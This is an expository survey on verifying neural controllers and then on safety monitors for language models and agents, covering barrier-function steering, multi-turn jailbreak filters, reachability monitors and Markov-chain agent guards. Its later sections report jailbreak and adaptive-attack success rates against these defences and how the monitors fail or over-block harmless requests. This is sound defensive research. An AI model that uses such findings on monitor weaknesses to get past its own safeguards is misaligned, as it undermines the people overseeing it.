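### Why set propagation stops at the camera

A reachability tool has to bound every step of the loop. It can bound the network's estimates for a set of images and the next positions for a set of steering angles. But it also needs every image that a given set of states can produce. These images also depend on the light, the weather, skid marks and the aircraft's position along the runway, none of which is part of the state. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established method for describing this set of images mathematically.

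Giving each pixel its own interval does not help much. A pixel on the centreline is bright when it shows a painted dash and dark when it shows a gap, so its interval must include both values. The resulting box contains the real images, but also every speckled mixture of bright and dark pixels, for which the network's estimate may be almost anything.

Tighter bounds are possible if the scene's geometry is known. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes linear bounds on each pixel as objects move or turn, then passes these bounds through the controller and the plant. This requires a formula that maps states to images, which is rarely available for real scenes.

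### A network in place of the camera

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a generator, a network that turns a state into an image. They trained it as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated images from training images and the generator learns to produce images that the second network mistakes for training images. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and show a 200 m stretch of one runway. Besides p and θ, the generator has two inputs called latent variables, which account for differences between images of the same state, such as whether a dash is visible.

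The generator and the controller's network together form a single network with four inputs, so the verifier no longer has to analyze a set of 128-pixel images. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they bounded the steering angle over all permitted latent values and listed the cells that the aircraft could enter next.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is small. The result is inconclusive near the edges when the nose points outwards. They also analysed the motion from every starting position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°. The set of reachable cells shrinks towards the centreline and stops changing after 16 s. No step leaves this set, so the aircraft stays in it indefinitely, provided the generator can produce every image the camera takes.

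Katz and colleagues checked how well the generator covers the training images by computing the distance from each one to the nearest image the generator can produce. This check exposed a flaw in an alternative generator, which left out large parts of the centreline dashes. But the proof does not cover an image that is only close to a generated one. Katz and colleagues also reduced the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] after finding unrealistic images at its edges, so the final proof covers fewer images than the generator can produce.

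### Camera models with physical inputs

A GAN's latent variables have no direct physical meaning, so it is hard to tell which conditions a proof covers. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead uses physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng and Wang, 2025) uses no latent variables. Its model generates exactly one image per state and includes no variation in lighting. For a cart-pole, an improved way of splitting cells cut the share of undecided initial states from 21.88% to 8.18%.

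Akinwande and colleagues tested their method on a car that must brake before a stationary obstacle. The state consists of distance and speed, and the controller receives 20 images of 32 × 32 pixels per second for 11.9 s. They compared their results with those that Cai and colleagues published in 2025, for the same 10,000 cells of initial states:

| Camera model | Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | GPU-hours |
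|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

A cell counts as violated if a single simulated run from it fails, even if its other states are safe. The lighting may change freely from one image to the next, which makes the test stricter than real conditions. Of the 6,536 proofs for the grey GAN, 3,774 needed a backward search from the collision, combined with forward analysis as in FABRIC. Almost all the undecided cells in the last row are ones the procedure had not yet examined.

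The only complete result is for the grey GAN, the less faithful camera model. It scores 0.449 for structural similarity on unseen simulator images, where 1 means identical images, while the colour model scores 0.823. The colour result also depends on replacing the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a simpler convolutional one. The replacement misjudges distances by 0.38 m on average, compared with 0.17 m for the original. However, the procedure proved 120 cells with the replacement in about ten GPU-hours, and only 10 with the original. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to a camera.

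### A bound on the estimation error

A different method leaves images out of the analysis. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, write the network's estimate as

y = g(x) + v

where g(x) is the quantity that the network should estimate and v is its error. If |v| is at most η, a reachability tool can treat the error as a bounded disturbance to the controller's input. Without a model of the camera nobody can derive a worst-case η, so they use conformal prediction to get one that holds with a chosen probability.

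A single η for all states can make the proof impossible. Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 m of a painted line. At each step it moves back by half its estimated distance x + v from the line:

x′ = x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v

Within 0.2 m of the line, the vehicle's nose hides the paint and the error can reach 1.6 m. Everywhere else, the error is at most 0.4 m.

With η = 1.6 for all states, the vehicle can move from 0 to 0.8 and then to 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 m, which is outside the safe range. No tool can prove this model safe, because it really does contain unsafe runs. The real vehicle cannot make the second move, since its error at 0.8 m is at most 0.4 m. With a separate bound for each region, the calculation is:

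| Region | Largest error | Largest distance after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 m of the line | 1.6 m | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 m |
| Between 0.2 and 1 m | 0.4 m | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 m |

The interval [−1, 1] is therefore an inductive invariant. But if the two bounds come from conformal prediction, they hold only with a given probability and for runs no longer than the recorded ones, so the invariant proves safety only with that probability and for that length of time.

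### Dividing the state space

Waite and colleagues divide the range of one state variable into regions. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, extend the method to several variables, with cuts parallel to the axes. It works as follows:

1. Record runs with the controller in use, including the true states and the network's estimates.
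2. Use some of the runs to choose the regions.
3. For each remaining run and each region, find the largest error that occurs while the state is in that region.
4. For region i, choose a bound ηᵢ that a new run exceeds there with probability at most αᵢ.
5. Compute reachable sets, with an error of up to ηᵢ whenever the state is in region i.

With M regions, the probability that a new run exceeds its bounds somewhere is at most α₁ + α₂ + … + α_M, by the union bound. If this sum is 5%, the reachable sets contain the whole run with probability at least 95%.

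The first version gives every region the same share, 5%/M. The extended version can give a larger share to regions with large errors, where excluding a few more outliers lowers the bound most. Both versions divide the 5% among the regions, so adding regions generally reduces the number of errors that can be excluded in each. With 1,500 calibration runs, the bound leaves out up to 74 of the largest errors if there is a single region, but only nine per region if there are seven with equal shares.

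Both papers use a genetic algorithm to choose the cuts. It starts with random divisions, then repeatedly keeps the better half and combines and randomly changes them. A division scores well if its error bounds are small, especially in regions the system visits often and in early steps, because early errors have the most time to grow.

When a reachable set overlaps several regions, the tool has to follow each part as a separate branch, which can take far more time than using one bound. To limit the branching, Geng and colleagues group branches whose sets have nearby midpoints and enclose each group in one larger set.

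### A mountain car and a racing car

The first test is Mountain Car, a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and has to gain speed by rolling back first. A network estimates its position from an image of 400 × 600 pixels, while the controller receives the true speed. Of 4,000 recorded runs, 500 served to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The tool Verisig computed reachable sets for 90 steps at 95% confidence, with the initial positions divided into 200 pieces. These are results from the February paper by Waite and colleagues:

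| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| One for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one bound, the set covers more than half of the track, which is 1.8 wide. The bound that varies with time uses the weighting method by Cleaveland and colleagues. In the December paper, Geng and colleagues used more runs to choose the weights for that method, which reduced its widest set to 0.177. Using seven regions still gives narrower sets, but the total computing time is 256 hours, compared with 48. Both papers report the sizes of the sets but no proof that the car reaches the top.

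The 95% is also too high for the sets in the table. The recorded runs start between −0.55 and −0.45, but these sets start only from the middle fifth of that range, [−0.51, −0.49]. All of the permitted 5% of failures could be runs that start in that fifth, so the guarantee for those runs is only 1 − 0.05/0.2 = 75%. The 95% does apply to the sets that Waite and colleagues computed from the full range for the version with seven regions.

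The second test simulates a one-tenth-scale racing car turning a corner between walls. The car uses a laser scanner instead of a camera, but the analysis is the same. The controller steers fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the estimated error, so whenever a reachable set allows either sign, the tool has to trace the car's motion under both commands.

Using nine regions, Geng and colleagues showed at 95% confidence that the car, starting at a random point in a 0.2 × 1 m box, stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls for 5 s. The computation took 212.5 hours with at most 300 branches per step. Lowering the limit to 100 gave the same distance in 109 hours, while lowering it to 25 gave only 9 cm in 49 hours.

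The best result with time-varying bounds was 19.99 cm in 198 hours, so using regions improved the result by about a centimetre. The total area of the reachable sets was practically the same. Dividing the state space therefore helped a great deal on Mountain Car but hardly at all here.

### The error as an adversary

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis models the estimation error as chosen by an adversary trying to make the system fail. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) assume that the controller π receives x + e instead of the true state x. The adversary can choose any error e within fixed bounds at every moment.

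Let l(x) be the distance from x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign inside the unsafe set. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value of l that the opponent can force between time t and the time limit T. At the time limit, V(x, T) = l(x). For a short time step δ, earlier values follow by working backwards:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), minₑ V(x + δ·f(x, π(x + e)), t + δ) }

where f gives the plant's rate of change. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the limit of this rule as δ shrinks, and a program solves it on a grid of states. If V is positive at the start, no sequence of permitted errors leads to an unsafe state.

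If the opponent makes the network always read the taxiing aircraft's heading 1° too high, or always 1° too low, the aircraft settles where the two terms of the steering rule cancel, 0.44/0.74 ≈ 0.6 m from the centreline. The opponent can also add an error in position and change both errors over time. Because the steering angle rises or falls steadily with each estimate, the worst error is always at one end of its range, so the program can find it exactly.

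Lin and colleagues analysed the same steering rule over 20 s, with the aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead. On a grid with 101 points for each of three state variables, each solution took at most two seconds on a graphics processor. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway holds with error bounds wide enough to contain 99.68% of the errors on a test set of simulator images. It fails when the bounds are widened to contain 99.7%, though it still succeeds for some other steering gains.

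That percentage applies to individual images, and each run contains many. If the network reads one image per second and its errors are independent, a 20 s run has about a 6% chance of containing at least one larger error. Such an error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer covers the run. The conformal method avoids this problem because it uses the largest error in each run.

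In another test, a rover navigates at night with its headlights off. The permitted error grows by 0.1 m per second in each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading until the rover switches on its lights. Lin and colleagues used the solution to calculate how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. For comparison, they ran 10,000 random simulations from each grid state, but the simulations missed many of the unsafe states.

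If the rover's controller is a neural network, finding the worst error exactly is too hard. Instead, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands that the network can give, and the opponent may choose any command within these bounds. This method is sound but can overstate the danger. In a simplified rover test, NNV's set of possibly unsafe states was still 1.9 times as large as this method's for a time limit of 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 s. NNV enclosed its set in a box after every step, so the wrapping effect explains much of the growth.

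The grid limits the method to a few state variables, as it does for the reachable tubes that DeepReach approximates. The solution between grid points is a numerical approximation, so the result is less strict than a sound enclosure. The program looks for the worst error at each state separately, so it could use a different error bound for each region, though Lin and colleagues did not try this.

### Conditions missing from the data

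Katz and colleagues left other weather conditions and times of day to future work. Their proof does not apply if snow covers the centreline or a truck is parked on the runway, because the generator never learned to produce such images. A world model with physical inputs makes some of these limits explicit. If a proof covers a stated range of lighting, an operator can measure the light to check that it is within that range before using the controller. But the model has no input for an object that never appears in the training images, so a proof cannot state a range that covers it.

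Conformal bounds may fail when conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. For Mountain Car, Waite and colleagues trained the perception network on images with different levels of contrast, then ran it on blurred images. But the calibration and test runs had the same kind and amount of blur, so the results do not show that the bounds hold for a disturbance absent from the calibration runs. They leave calibration with runs from another controller to future work.

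Some states may also have no data. If no recorded run entered a region, the method by Geng and colleagues uses the error bound from a neighbouring region. The 95% guarantee can still hold because runs rarely enter such a region, but a car that does enter it may have a much larger error.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis can account for errors from any cause, including snow or a truck, as long as they stay within the assumed bounds. Test images without snow or trucks can't show how large the errors they cause would be. An engineer can assume wider bounds, but for the taxiing aircraft the proof already fails when the bounds cover slightly more than 99.68% of the errors on ordinary images.

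## Language models as partly known transition systems

Engineers know how the taxiing aircraft moves, but they have no equation for the next camera image. Similarly, a language model's developer knows every weight and can calculate how the model responds to any given text, but nobody has a rule for the user's next message or the next tool result.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one and adds it to the text. This gives transition systems on three scales:

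| Setting | State | Transition | Example of an unsafe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | the prompt and all tokens so far | the program adds a token | the text is offensive |
| Dialogue | all messages so far | the user writes and the model replies | a reply explains how to commit a crime |
| Software agent | the agent's memory, past tool calls and surroundings | the agent acts and receives a result | the agent has exceeded its budget |

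The last row follows *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods for agents.

In the first two settings, a strict safety property is usually either false or infeasible to check. Plain random sampling gives every token a positive probability, so every text up to the length limit is reachable, including unsafe ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so each prompt has only one reply, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. Set propagation is also infeasible at this scale. The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons, while the smallest language model discussed below has about 1.5 billion weights.

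Researchers therefore replace the full state with a smaller one, learn from recorded runs which smaller states are dangerous, and intervene when the system approaches them. Any guarantee depends on how well the smaller state and the learned functions represent the real system.

### Predicting where a reply is heading

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies backward reachable tubes to single replies. A language model's exact state includes stored results for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal keep only the vector that layer 20 computes for the latest token, and they assume greedy decoding. This vector does not fully determine what follows, because two texts can have similar vectors but different stored results.

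A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive. The score is l = 0.5 − c, and a text fails if l ≤ 0. As in Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, the value V of a state is the lowest score from that token to the end of the reply. The method approximates V by working backwards from the last token.

Suppose the scores in a four-token reply are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The values are then −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, so an exact monitor would raise an alarm at the first token. A simpler version of the method labels every token with the final score, 0.1, so it raises no alarm.

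For each language model, Karnik and Bansal train a network to predict V from the vector, using the model's replies to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. The monitor flags a reply when the predicted value is zero or less. When the value reaches a chosen threshold, the program steers the reply by trying small random changes to the vector and keeping the one with the highest predicted value.

Karnik and Bansal write that a harmful reply is inevitable once V ≤ 0. This is true of the exact value, under greedy decoding without steering, if the classifier defines what is harmful, but not of the trained network's estimate. On Llama2-7b, the monitor caught 98.5% of offensive replies but also flagged 25% of inoffensive ones. About 14% of the model's replies to the BeaverTails test prompts are offensive, so at these error rates about 61% of the alarms would be false.

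The next table covers only prompts that led to offensive replies without steering, averaged over three datasets. It shows the percentage of replies that were inoffensive after steering. SAP and RE-Control are earlier methods that also modify a model's internal vectors:

| Model | SAP | RE-Control | Final score only | Working backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12 | 33 | 85 | 85 |
| Llama2-7b | 19 | 48 | 71 | 73 |
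| Ministral-8B | 22 | 38 | 67 | 69 |
| Falcon-7B | 30 | 17 | 29 | 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40 | 40 | 61 | 67 |

Even the best version left 15% to 46% of these replies offensive. The true failure rate may be higher, because the same classifier was used for training and evaluation, so a steered reply that is still offensive but misclassified counts as a success. Steering also made replies less relevant to their prompts. For example, one steered reply contained a request for the reader to imagine being a snowstorm.

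### Steering with a barrier function

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, also modify the vectors at layer 20, but use barrier functions instead of predicted values. They train each barrier b to be positive on vectors from safe replies and negative on vectors from unsafe ones. If a vector h has a negative b(h), the program replaces it. It chooses the change u from the previous token's vector to be as close as possible to the original change, subject to

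∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0

where ∇b is the gradient of b and α sets the steering strength.

A vector can satisfy this condition and still be unsafe. For example, let the vector be a single number, with b(h) = h and α = 0.01. Suppose it goes from −0.5 to −1. The condition requires u ≥ 0.01, so the program replaces −1 with −0.49, which is still on the unsafe side.

The theorem by Tran and colleagues guarantees only that, close to the current vector, safe states stay safe and unsafe ones move towards safety. It assumes that steering directly controls how the vector changes, but in the real model the next vector also depends on which token the program picks. Tran and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended property and that it is not a worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

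They tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful text. Nine attack methods supplied the training data, and the tests used the same methods with new harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which targets defended models, was not part of the training. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded:

| Model | Nine known methods, before | After | Adaptive attack, before | After |
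|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 24.8 |

Almost complete protection against known attacks is weak evidence of protection against new ones. On Gemma-2-9B, no known attack succeeded, but more than half of the adaptive attacks did.

Stronger steering made Qwen2-1.5B more resistant to the adaptive attack but much less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless test requests, compared with 28% without steering. Even with α = 0.01, its score on a school mathematics test fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, so the paper's claim that steering preserves usefulness does not hold for this model.

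*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) applies a related tool, barrier Lyapunov functions, to text generation.

### A barrier for whole conversations

Some jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore treat each exchange as one transition. A standard embedding model turns the user's message into a vector uₖ, and a trained network f updates a state of 768 numbers:

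xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ), starting from x₀ = 0

A second network learns to predict the reply's vector from xₖ and uₖ, so the state has to encode information about the conversation. The training conversations are attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as unsafe.

A third network predicts this rating before the model replies. Let h(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) be the predicted probability of a 5 minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. The filter blocks the message if h + η ≥ 0, where η is a safety margin. The barrier function is the largest value of h + η over all messages the user might plausibly send next. If this value is negative, none of those messages is dangerous in the current state.

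Hu and colleagues prove that a dialogue stays safe if the barrier is negative now and remains negative after every possible next message. The theorem holds for the learned system, but three gaps separate it from the real one:

- The proof treats a predicted safe rating as a truly safe reply, so it assumes that the predictor makes no mistakes.
- Nobody can compute the maximum over all possible messages. Training treats the recorded attack messages as the worst case, and in use the filter checks only the message it receives.
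- The state update uses the user's messages but not the model's actual replies. Two models that answer the same messages differently are in the same state.

The third gap also has an advantage, because the filter works with models whose weights are secret. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded with η = 0.001, for three published attack methods:

| Model | ActorAttack, before and after | Crescendo, before and after | Opposite-day, before and after |
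|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5 → 4.0 | 45.0 → 18.0 | 40.5 → 15.0 |

If the theorem's conditions held for the real dialogues, every figure after filtering would be zero. The filter is still useful, and it also reduced the success of attack methods that Hu and colleagues excluded from the training data.

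The filter also blocks many harmless questions. GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 87.0% to 62.7%. Since a blocked question counts as wrong, the filter blocked about 28% of the questions that GPT-4o would have answered correctly. With η = 0, the score is 85.1%, but 48.5% of Crescendo attacks succeed. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise.

They also tested attacks that take the filter into account, and the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo with η = 0 rose only from 43.0% to 43.5%. The test was weak because it selected the messages that the filter rated most dangerous, which are also the ones the filter is most likely to block. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a different defence, uses the released filter as a baseline and calls it the closest published defence that follows the whole conversation and has released code.

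### Markov chains learned from an agent's runs

Agents act on their surroundings, so an engineer can often describe an unsafe state without judging any text. *ProbGuard* (formerly *Pro2Guard*; Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. An expert chooses a few true-or-false conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of their values is one state.

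The method counts how often recorded runs go from one state to another. In the stove example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", a probability of about 17%. The method adds one to the count of every transition the expert's rules allow, so that unseen transitions don't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a transition system with a fixed probability for each transition.

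The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose that from state A the agent finishes safely with probability 0.9 and goes to state B otherwise. From B, it returns to A with probability 0.7 and becomes unsafe with probability 0.3. The risk r from A satisfies

r = 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7r)

so r is about 3.2%, and the risk from B is 0.3 + 0.7r, about 32%. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it lets the agent continue in A but intervenes in B.

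Wang and colleagues tested two interventions on a simulated household agent that runs on GPT-4o-mini, with tasks from SafeAgentBench. "Stop" ends the run, while "warn" adds a description of the risk to the prompt and lets the agent choose again:

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
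| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserve most of the agent's usefulness, but about one run in seven still becomes unsafe. The strictest stopping rule prevents most unsafe runs, largely because it stops most runs before they finish.

Wang and colleagues also applied the same monitor to Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. They report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation with θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe test run. With θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and the average warning time in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds.

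The paper includes a statistical guarantee that, with enough runs, the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. This requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs per task for the household agent. For driving, a weaker version of the guarantee requires 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply to any of the monitors they tested, because the tests used 30 runs for each chain.

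The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts determine what is likely to happen next. If the agent behaves differently after an earlier error that none of these facts record, more runs will not correct the chain.

Work on this approach continues. *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts when agents will violate safety rules and names Pro2Guard as its closest predecessor. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses Markov chains to study agents' reliability.

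### A hundred safe observations

The calculation that bounds a controller's failure rate from a count of safe runs also applies to single transitions. If an agent visits a state 100 times, independently, and never makes an unsafe transition from it, the unsafe rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, since an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of making 100 safe transitions in a row. With 30 safe visits, the limit is 9.5%.

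At a rate of 3% per visit, an agent that keeps running would have about a 78% probability of making at least one unsafe transition over 50 visits. To show with 95% confidence that the 50-visit probability is below 1%, an engineer needs to observe nearly 15,000 visits without an unsafe transition.

These limits no longer hold once an attacker has studied the defence, the language model is updated, or its tools change.

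### Rules enforced outside the model

A guarantee can hold for the real agent if the proof does not depend on what the model will do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes systems that treat the language model as a source of arbitrary choices and verify the program around it. One tool, AgentProof, translates safety policies into small automata and checks them against a graph of the agent's workflow.

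Suppose an agent may spend at most $100, and let s be the amount it has spent, starting at 0. When the model requests a payment p, a separate program carries it out only if p is positive and s + p ≤ 100. The set 0 ≤ s ≤ 100 is then an inductive invariant, whatever the model outputs and whatever input it receives from a user or web page. Like the control envelope for cars, the payment program allows every safe action, and the proof still holds after any change to the model's weights.

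The proof holds only if the payment program is correct and the agent has no other way to pay. Even then, the agent can spend the whole $100 on the wrong things. The method works because a program can check the payment limit exactly. Nobody has an exact test for dangerous text, so a program that blocks such text must rely on a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes.
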